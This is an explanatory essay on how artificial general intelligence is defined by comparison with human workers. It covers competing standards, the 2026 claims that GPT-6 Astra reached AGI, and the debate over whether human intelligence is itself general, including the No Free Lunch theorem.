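# Defining AGI by comparison with human workers: the problem of human specialisation and error

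## What AGI and "human-level" are taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle a wide range of tasks, unlike a program built for a single task such as chess. The term dates from the late 1990s, and the people who use it have never agreed on how wide the range must be or how well the machine must perform. As shorthand, they usually describe AGI as a machine that can do any job a human can, or that has reached "human-level" intelligence.

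The way people divide up work makes that comparison hard to apply. Few people can both remove an appendix and rewire a house, yet "any job a human can do" covers both. The phrase could describe a machine as capable as one person or one as capable as the whole workforce, which is a much higher standard. Trained people also make mistakes, so even a comparison limited to surgery must specify how good a surgeon the machine has to match. A claim that a machine is "human-level" therefore needs to state which people it is being compared with, on what task and under what conditions.

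At least three standards fit the shorthand. Under the typical-person standard, the machine must match what one ordinary adult can do across tasks. Ordinary adults can hold a conversation, plan a trip and fill in a form, but they cannot operate on a patient or install a fuse box, so a machine could meet this standard and be unable to do either. The specialist-in-each-job standard is far higher, and no human has ever met it, because it requires the machine to match, in every job, someone trained for that job. Under the trainable-person standard, the machine must be able to learn any job a person could be trained for, given comparable training. It may start out knowing nothing about surgery or wiring, as a school-leaver does, provided it can learn either.

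### The main wordings

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote his definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. It covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any part of an operation that would otherwise need "a human intelligence". The test is whether a system could replace a person in a job. That person would normally be trained for the job, so the wording points towards the specialist-in-each-job standard.

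Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who made it the title of a book. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the book's definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. The definition does not mention humans. Goertzel still sees little special about them as a benchmark, and told Musser in the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

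Early users of the term "AGI" cared mainly about breadth. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return the field to broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" aimed at everyone working on narrower problems.

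In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI later dropped physical tasks, once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That left cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. In the example above, this excludes most of the electrician's job and the manual part of the surgeon's.

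OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is presumably with the people paid to do that work, which again suggests the standard of a specialist in each job, relaxed by the word "most". When Fortune (2026) restated the definition this September, it described a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. A machine that outperformed lawyers, programmers and accountants but could not wire a house might meet the original definition and would certainly fail Fortune's version. OpenAI now relies less on the term. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new statement of principles by the chief executive, Sam Altman, as "less AGI, more power question".

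Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". "Humans" could mean people collectively, in which case the tasks include proving theorems and diagnosing rare diseases, and the system has to match specialists in each. The phrase could also cover only what people in general can do, which is a much shorter list and requires the system only to match a typical person.

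*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives the clearest statement of something like the typical-person standard. It requires the machine to have the cognitive versatility and proficiency "of a well-educated adult". The comparison with a single adult fits the researchers' method, which is to give AI systems adapted versions of the test batteries that psychologists use on individual people. "Well-educated" still sets the bar somewhat above the ordinary adult.

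### Doing tasks or learning them

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, offer two questions for sorting these wordings. The first is whether the system must be able to *do* the tasks out of the box or be able to *learn* them. The second is which tasks the definition covers: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Combining the answers gives eight possible kinds of definition.

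OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, and limits the range to economically valuable tasks that humans can do. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed a similar standard, that a human-level system should be able to perform the tasks people are paid for. Hassabis's phrase and the "well-educated adult" definition also concern what a system can do, but their range is what humans can do, excluding physical tasks. Gubrud's wording is mostly about doing, though a system that can "acquire" knowledge must learn something. The definition in Goertzel's book requires both doing and learning, and doesn't limit the range to what humans can do. Universal intelligence, the formal idea that Legg developed with Marcus Hutter, is the broadest. It is the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, and makes no reference to people.

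Sorted like this, nearly all the best-known definitions that mention humans concern what a system does. The trainable-person standard has the least support in the official definitions, which is odd, because it is close to what many people mean when they call human intelligence general. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the view that human intelligence is general because it can specialise in medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. They reject it because they think humans are not general in any meaningful sense, but they consider it closer to the truth than a view based on the skills of the average educated adult.

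They also prefer learning as a criterion because it has a natural measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition based on doing needs a growing set of tests, one for each thing the system is supposed to do. This advantage seems real but smaller than they suggest, because someone still has to choose the new tasks, and a system that learns video games quickly may be slow to learn bookkeeping.

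It is also not always obvious what is wrong with a definition. Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition twice in their table of failed definitions. In one entry they attribute it to OpenAI and fault it as impossible to assess. A few rows earlier, they attribute the same words to a Google DeepMind paper and fault them as inconsistent, because a definition limited to economically valuable tasks is not general. They do note that some definitions fail in more than one way.

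### Breadth and level of performance

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, regardless of how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else. Musser contrasts the calculator with the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task a user typed.

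Someone who cares only about breadth can therefore conclude that AGI arrived some time ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, does. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and Peter Norvig had already argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He thinks many people who now say "AGI" mean artificial superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, whereas today's models are trained on most of the internet. Because the two men use different criteria, they could disagree about whether a model is an AGI even if they accepted all the same facts about it.

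Comparison with human workers tends to obscure the distinction between breadth and level because one phrase sets both, with "any job" setting the breadth and "a human" setting the level. The typical-person standard combines a broad range with a modest level. The specialist-in-each-job standard keeps the range broad but raises the level to that of a trained worker in every job. Under the trainable-person standard, the level is whatever a person would reach after training, so a test on the first day reveals little.

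### The claims of September 2026

These differences became a public argument on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model designed to work directly in ordinary software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

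Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, describes the term AGI as marketing and quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman calls it a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

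Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, shortly before the launch. He said that what matters is whether a system behaves like "something that can learn, that can learn from you, that can adapt" to its user's needs. This criterion is about learning, while the charter's is about outperforming people at work, so a model could satisfy either one and fail the other. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

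Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. He posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and the Nvidia chips that OpenAI had trained it on. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company, and that he did not mention this benchmark in the September post. It would have been a strange measure of human-level ability, since almost every human would fail it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

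The critics also had trouble keeping to one standard. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have drawn up a list of ten tasks for a would-be AGI, which Roytburg presents as a way to make the "well-educated adult" concrete. Plenty of adults can do some of the tasks, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours, but very few can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which is also on the list. Forrester complains that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. The economist Basil Halperin, quoted by Roytburg, gave an earlier model, GPT-5.6, the more ordinary task of moving some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. His complaint is fair by the typical-person standard, though it concerns a different model from the one Huang was praising.

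The most systematic reply came on 10 September from the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society therefore assessed Astra against many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation; Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; tests from work on robots, video games and self-driving cars; and the Marcus and Brundage list.

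The evidence was patchy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests tasks on a computer desktop. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. The comparison table lists each test, what it evaluates and Astra's result. It has no column for how well people do, so it shows that Astra is strong in many areas but not whether it matches an ordinary adult, a specialist or neither.

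ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, even though the model achieved some of its most striking scores on ARC Prize's test of learning in unfamiliar environments. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

The AGI Society also raised a question about what counts as one machine. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The society holds that abilities spread across several AI systems do not necessarily belong to Astra. Applying the same rule to humans complicates the comparison, because "humans" can do both surgery and wiring only if one combines the abilities of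 different people.

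## The argument over whether human intelligence is general

Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with humans assumes that human intelligence is general. Several prominent researchers think it is not, citing tasks that people do very badly and a mathematical theorem that seems to rule out general learners. Their opponents reply that humans evolved to hunt and gather but now build airliners, and that "general" is a fair word for whatever made this possible.

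### Yampolskiy's proof

The most formal version of the denial comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, which followed an earlier version called *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He begins with an imaginary product launch. A company announces a human-level AI, and a tester asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and the company explains that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy concludes that "human-level" and "general" must mean different things, and sets out to prove it. His argument has two premises:

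1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. Other agents can learn some tasks that no human can learn.
3. Therefore humans are not general.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on whether the premises are true. To support the second premise, Yampolskiy lists things that specialised AI systems could already do by 2020. They could estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the retina whether a person smokes. He thinks unaided humans could never learn to do these things to any degree.

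It is hard to establish that humans can't learn a task, because a task that nobody has learned may still be learnable. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information on a given task, then showing that even a 120-year life would be too short to learn it. He doesn't do this calculation for any of his examples. Some of them also seem to concern bodies more than minds. A person might fail to communicate through heat emissions, for example, because they lack the right organs. Still, the second premise is probably true, since it needs only one good example.

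The first premise comes close to stipulating the result, because under its definition a single unlearnable task disqualifies humans, however many thousands of others they can learn. Yampolskiy also quotes a definition from Wikipedia, on which an AGI can understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can. Humans meet that definition automatically, so in both cases the result comes from the definition rather than from a discovery about people.

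No machine could satisfy the first premise either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe the relevant result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, one can build a string that the program gets entirely wrong, by always choosing the digit it rates less likely. A second program, which contains a copy of the first and always predicts the opposite digit, gets every digit of that string right and needs about the same computing time. The same method then produces a string that the second program gets entirely wrong, and so on without end.

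For every predictor that a computer can run, another succeeds where it fails. Yampolskiy could object that the second predictor's answer is built in rather than learned, but every learner has something built in, and he does not say how much is allowed. Taken literally, his premise excludes humans along with every AI that anyone could build. He cannot want this, because he expects AGI, which he equates with superintelligence, to exist and to invent technologies that people never considered possible.

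### Tasks people do badly

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, gave another argument in a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. He imagined cutting someone's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserting a device that connects each fibre to a random position on the brain's side of the cut. The connections then stay fixed for life. LeCun said there was "no way in hell" that the person would learn to see as well as other people do, even if the operation took place in infancy.

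His reason is that neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours. This normally works well because nearby points in a scene usually belong to the same object, and signals from them reach nearby places in the brain. After the shuffle, signals from neighbouring points would reach distant, unconnected neurons.

The shuffle destroys no information, because every signal still arrives and each one always goes to the same wrong place. A learning system with no built-in expectation about which inputs belong together would learn from the shuffled signals just as easily as from the originals. LeCun's example is only a thought experiment, but it makes a plausible case that human vision depends on an assumption about how the world is laid out, and would work badly if that assumption failed.

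LeCun also made a much weaker counting argument. He treated each optic nerve fibre as either active or inactive, so a million fibres allow 2^1,000,000 patterns. A recognition task assigns a yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. The visual cortex can perform only a minute fraction of them, and LeCun concluded that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

But the same is true of any physical device. A typical task in this collection has no description much shorter than the full list of its answers, which would have 2^1,000,000 entries. That number has more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no computer could store the list. The count therefore can't show that humans are specialised compared with anything else.

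*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives examples that people can try themselves. One is the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. It is hard for computers, yet people do well on small cases. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), people come within 10% of the shortest possible tour for up to 120 points, and the time they take grows only in proportion to the number of points.

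People who are good at finding the shortest tour are much worse at finding the longest. Chollet notes that they then do worse than one of the simplest methods, which is to go each time to the farthest unvisited point. If people found short tours by general reasoning, they should be about equally good at finding long ones. The gap suggests that they rely on perception, which suits finding a short route across a landscape. Chollet also notes that people are excellent at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively helpless in four. His other examples of human weakness are multiplying ten-digit numbers and planning more than a few years ahead.

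These examples are good evidence that unaided human thinking is specialised, but weaker evidence about what people can *learn*. Anyone can learn the farthest-point rule in a minute and apply it with a ruler, and would then no longer do worse than the rule. Schoolchildren learn to multiply ten-digit numbers on paper, and mathematicians prove theorems about four-dimensional space that they cannot picture. Whether humans are "unable" to do these things depends on whether pencil, paper and other people's methods count as part of the human. Yampolskiy restricts his claim to people without computers. Chollet concedes in a footnote that humanity may be able to solve such problems collectively, though he considers this gain in generality incremental and still far from universal.

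Chollet takes a moderate position, comparing intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved, roughly speaking, for running on the East African savannah. They can also climb Everest, play basketball and swim across lakes, but they would die almost anywhere in the universe outside Earth. He concludes that human bodies are general in a limited sense, and that human minds are too. On this view, generality is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of tasks.

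### The No Free Lunch theorem

Chollet and Goldfeder et al. both appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In the version about learning, a learner sees the right answers for some inputs and must predict the answers for the rest. All learners have the same accuracy on the unseen inputs when it is averaged over every possible problem, weighted equally. For yes-or-no questions this is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

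A small case shows why. Suppose a lamp is either on or off on each of three days. A learner sees what happens on Monday and Tuesday and must predict Wednesday. There are only eight possible histories, so one can check a rule against all of them. Here are two opposite rules:

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Rule 1: same as Tuesday | Rule 2: opposite of Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | right | wrong |
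| off | off | on | wrong | right |
| off | on | off | wrong | right |
| off | on | on | right | wrong |
| on | off | off | right | wrong |
| on | off | on | wrong | right |
| on | on | off | wrong | right |
| on | on | on | right | wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight, and a cleverer rule would do no better. The eight histories form four pairs that agree on Monday and Tuesday and differ only on Wednesday. The learner sees the same evidence in both histories in a pair, so it must make the same prediction for both, which will be right for one and wrong for the other.

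The general proof uses the same counting. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions that assign one of *k* answers to each of *n* inputs. After a learner has seen *m* of the inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit the evidence. For any unseen input, each possible answer comes from k^(n−m−1) of these functions, or 1/k of them. In the lamp example, *n* is 3, *k* is 2 and *m* is 2, so two histories remain, one for each answer.

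In their own example, the inputs and answers both run from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Almost everyone would guess 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are evenly divided among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them is a cubic formula that sends 0 to 9. Nothing in the observations favours the obvious guess over the cubic, so the learner has to supply the preference, which researchers call an inductive bias.

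The argument that a general learner is impossible is weak because it weights all possibilities equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that if every sequence of sky colours were equally probable, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as likely as blue tomorrow. The past would carry no information about the future, so there would be nothing to learn. Equal weighting therefore assumes a world without patterns, even though it can look neutral.

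In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use compression to make this precise. Data with a pattern have a short description. For example, "a million zeros" takes far less space than the zeros themselves. Among all strings of binary digits of a given length, at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 digits or more. So a problem drawn at random from the theorem's collection is almost certain to be patternless noise, whereas real datasets compress a great deal.

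Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether patterns in one field resemble those in another. They arranged the numbers from tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts into squares, as if they were pictures, and fed them to neural networks designed for image recognition. The networks generalised from the tables even though these had no spatial layout to exploit, and the researchers proved bounds on the error that explained most of this performance. They attribute it to the networks' bias towards simple patterns, which are also common in the data. A single learner with that bias can therefore handle many kinds of problem that people encounter, even though it does no better than chance on average across all conceivable ones.

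This makes the theorem much weaker as an argument about humans. The theorem applies equally to every learner, including any future AI, so it does not show that people are narrow. It does, however, mean that "general" is incomplete until one names a range of problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning presupposes some structured collection of tasks, whether or not anyone states it.

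An AI that contains many algorithms and chooses among them is itself an algorithm, so it cannot escape the theorem, although Yampolskiy thinks it can. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for learning which bias to use from past problems. They consider the best available answer to be Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. It can match any predictor that a computer can run, apart from a penalty that is sometimes large, but no computer can run Solomonoff induction itself.

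Goldfeder and colleagues restate the No Free Lunch theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite supply over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a more focused system will beat it. This is a reasonable worry about limited energy, but it differs from the theorem, which would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument also depends on each task needing its own share, and Goldblum's results suggest that many tasks can use the same share.

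### LeCun, Hassabis and Magnus Carlsen

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. In *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, Sullivan quotes him as saying that human generality is "simply an illusion". LeCun argued that people seem general to themselves because they consider only the problems they can think of.

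Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the reply. Hassabis accepted that in practice, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it has to learn. But he argued that a general architecture is, in principle, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains, and large AI models trained on broad data, as approximate Turing machines.

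A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules, and with suitable rules it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with enough paper and patience can follow the same rules by hand. The brain only approximates a Turing machine because its memory is finite and it makes mistakes.

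Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in 2026 that they had not confused the two ideas and that humans have neither. They consider it far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots."

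Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main illustration. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player in history, but ordinary computers beat him easily, and writing a program that can do so is no longer especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is "not objectively good at chess", only good for a human. LeCun said on the podcast that this is because good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people have too little memory for it.

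The facts about Carlsen are right, but the meaning of "objectively good" is unclear. Chess programs are also good only in comparison with other players, since nobody knows what perfect play looks like. More importantly, the example concerns level of performance, not breadth. Carlsen's losses to a computer show that humans cannot become nearly as good at chess as machines, but they are not evidence about how many other things he could have learned instead.

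Hassabis's Turing-machine argument has the opposite weakness, because it sets the bar for generality too low. A 1980s home computer with enough memory would also count as an approximate Turing machine, and nobody calls it intelligent. Carrying out a procedure is also different from learning one. Suppose Carlsen worked through a chess program by hand, and the program examined a million positions before each move. At one minute per position, without sleep, a single move would take almost two years. He would be playing far above his own level, but it would be odd to say that he had learned to play that well.

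The reply about finite resources also applies too broadly. Every real system has limited time and memory, so if those limits make humans non-general, they make every possible AI non-general too. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this consequence and want the field to stop aiming for generality. But then "general" no longer distinguishes a person from a pocket calculator, and the clear difference in breadth between them still needs a name.

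### What people have done outside their evolutionary past

Hassabis's second reply seems stronger than the one about Turing machines. He used LeCun's own example of chess against him, saying it was amazing that humans could have invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering".

On this view, "general intelligence" is a name for something people noticed before anyone tried to define it. Beavers build dams and bees build honeycomb, largely by instinct. Humans have no instinct for either, but can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Chimpanzees have brains built on much the same plan, but the range of things they can learn to do is far narrower. The word "general" marks this large difference of degree between humans and other animals. It doesn't imply that people can learn everything, or learn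 everything equally easily. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is much easier to program into a computer.

People's ability to learn chess and linear algebra, the second of which is Chollet's example, fits badly with the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt superbly only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Neither was one of those tasks. The range can be stretched to include them, for example by saying that humans evolved to reason about space and to follow rules. But if it is stretched enough, it covers most of what anyone has ever learned, and calling it narrow is hard to justify.

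LeCun's point about blind spots is the best response. A list of human achievements includes only the subjects in which humans succeeded, so it will make them look general however narrow they are. In the 2019 interview he gave the example of a gas, which people describe by its pressure, volume and temperature, treating the motion of individual molecules as random heat. That motion could contain strong patterns that human brains are not equipped to notice.

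He may be right, though the claim that people cannot even conceive of tasks beyond them is too strong. People can describe the task in Yampolskiy's retina example and check the answers, but apparently cannot do it unaided. People have also built machines that reveal some of the blind spots.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

Much of the quarrel is verbal. The two sides agree that computers beat Carlsen, that people invented the 747, and that no learner can do without a bias. They differ in what they require before they will call something general:

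| Requirement for being "general" | Who applies it | Do people meet it? | Does anything else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can learn whatever any other agent can learn | Yampolskiy | No | No system that a computer can run |
| Can learn anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data | Hassabis | Yes, if brains are approximate Turing machines | Any computer with a suitable learning program |
| Can adapt to any task within real limits of time and memory | Goldfeder and colleagues | No | No |
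| Can learn many things that evolution did not prepare it for | Hassabis, in his remarks on chess and the 747 | Yes | Other animals, to a much smaller extent |

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is just semantics. They reply that semantics matter a great deal when a field is defining its goal, because researchers who think humans are general will aim to copy humans, which is too modest an ambition. That is a sensible reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence that a particular choice is correct.

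At least two questions would remain even if everyone agreed on the vocabulary. The first is how people learn subjects that are new to their species. They may have a flexible learning ability that works on almost anything, or they may succeed only where they can reuse older abilities such as navigation and language. The travelling salesperson results suggest that people reuse older abilities for that particular puzzle. Experiments on transfer, which test how training in one task affects performance in another, are relevant to the wider question.

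The second is how many *useful* tasks humans cannot do. The endless strings that a given predictor fails to predict are useless, as are nearly all of LeCun's 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks, but reading someone's health from a photograph of the eye is very useful. If there are many tasks like that, matching humans is a low target for AI, as Goldfeder and colleagues believe. But they don't define "utility", and nobody has a good way to count tasks that people have not thought of.

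Most of this matters little for the definition of AGI as a machine that can do any job a human can. Each job on the list is one that some human has already learned, so human limits in four dimensions do not remove any of them. Yampolskiy briefly mentions a more serious limit, which is that any individual can learn only a small subset of what people as a group can do. Only a tiny fraction of people, for example, can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. Humans have no easy way to copy skills between people and so combine them all in one person, but he thinks this is at least theoretically possible for AI. He argues that such a machine would on average outperform any single person, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". Even the trainable-person standard may therefore describe an ability that no actual person has.

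## Which person a machine should be compared with

Even if people count as general, someone still has to decide which people a "human-level" machine must match, and that choice can determine whether a machine qualifies. Suppose a surgeon, an electrician, a bookkeeper and a translator each take tests in all four jobs, marked out of 100. Each scores 90 in their own job and 20 in each of the others. A machine scores 60 in all four.

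| | Surgery | Wiring | Bookkeeping | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 90 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Electrician | 20 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Bookkeeper | 20 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Translator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 37.5 |
| Machine | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The machine has a higher average score than any of the four people. It easily passes the typical-person standard, since three of the four people score only 20 at any given job. It fails the specialist-in-each-job standard in all four jobs, by 30 points each. The trainable-person standard cannot be applied yet, because the table shows only the machine's current scores. The machine would pass if 60 was its score on the first day and it would reach 90 after training like the surgeon's, but it would fail if 60 is the best it will ever do.

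The averages can mislead because they give equal weight to three jobs that nobody asks the surgeon to do. If employers require a score of 80, each person can do one job and the machine can do none, even though its average is by far the highest.

"Typical" is also ambiguous. The median score in each job is 20, so a machine that scored 25 in every job would beat the median person in each, yet its average would be lower than that of anyone in the table. Nobody in the table scores exactly 20 in all four jobs or above 20 in all four, and few real people would be above the median across a wide range of tasks.

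### The case for comparing a machine with one person

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence. They start by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume that humans are generally intelligent and set aside the opposite view as coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI.

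Johnson, writing for the University of California, thinks general intelligence doesn't require perfection, because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, or universality, because no individual can do every cognitive task. In Johnson's view, a system also doesn't have to think as humans do or surpass them.

The argument depends mainly on the point about universality. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes essentially all of them is wrong. The surgeon in the table fails at wiring, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

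This is a good argument against using the specialist-in-each-job standard to define *intelligence*, but it doesn't show that the standard is useless for other purposes. Someone who wants to know whether machines could replace a hospital's staff has to compare them with the staff as a group, even though no single employee can do all the work.

To show that models qualify, Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

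- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in March 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
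- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make.

They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that the third is unnecessary. They add that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous).

The tiers compare the machine with different people. Almost any adult reaches the first, while very few could both solve PhD-level problems in several fields and win an olympiad gold medal. The tiers are still consistent, because Chen and colleagues offer them as evidence, and evidence can be stronger than a definition requires. But using the harder tiers as evidence assumes that whoever can do the hard tasks can also do the easy ones. Nobody checks whether a student with an olympiad medal can follow the plot of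 a film, because the student almost certainly can, but a machine with the same medal may or may not be able to.

In the discussion below the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that when an answer comes from an unaided human, that fact is evidence about how it was produced. Observers can therefore reasonably infer more from a person's answer than from the same answer given by a machine. His extreme case is an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible input, and so would pass any typed test without being intelligent at all. Maudlin concludes that output alone can never establish intelligence, which is a much more contested claim. His narrower point about what observers can infer is enough to show that a machine with expert results still needs to be tested on ordinary tasks.

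### Objections to the Nature comment

Daniel Story, another philosopher in that discussion, thinks the definition shifts partway through the argument. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When some critics object that language models have no body, Chen and colleagues call this anthropocentric bias, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story finds the reply puzzling because their own definition is anthropocentric. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement, so the alien might well be intelligent and still fall short of AGI as they define it.

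They could answer that they wrote "almost all" tasks and that movement is one of the exceptions, but then they would need to say how much a system can miss before it stops qualifying. Story's criticism seems right, though limited. The comment uses humans to set the range of tasks, then drops part of that range when machines can't manage it. *Turing cycles*, a post on a philosopher's blog, criticises the question in the comment's title more broadly. It describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

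Nature also published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on tests with intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Tests isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train models on the tests or on closely similar material. The same behaviour can also come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody took this as proof of flexible reasoning.

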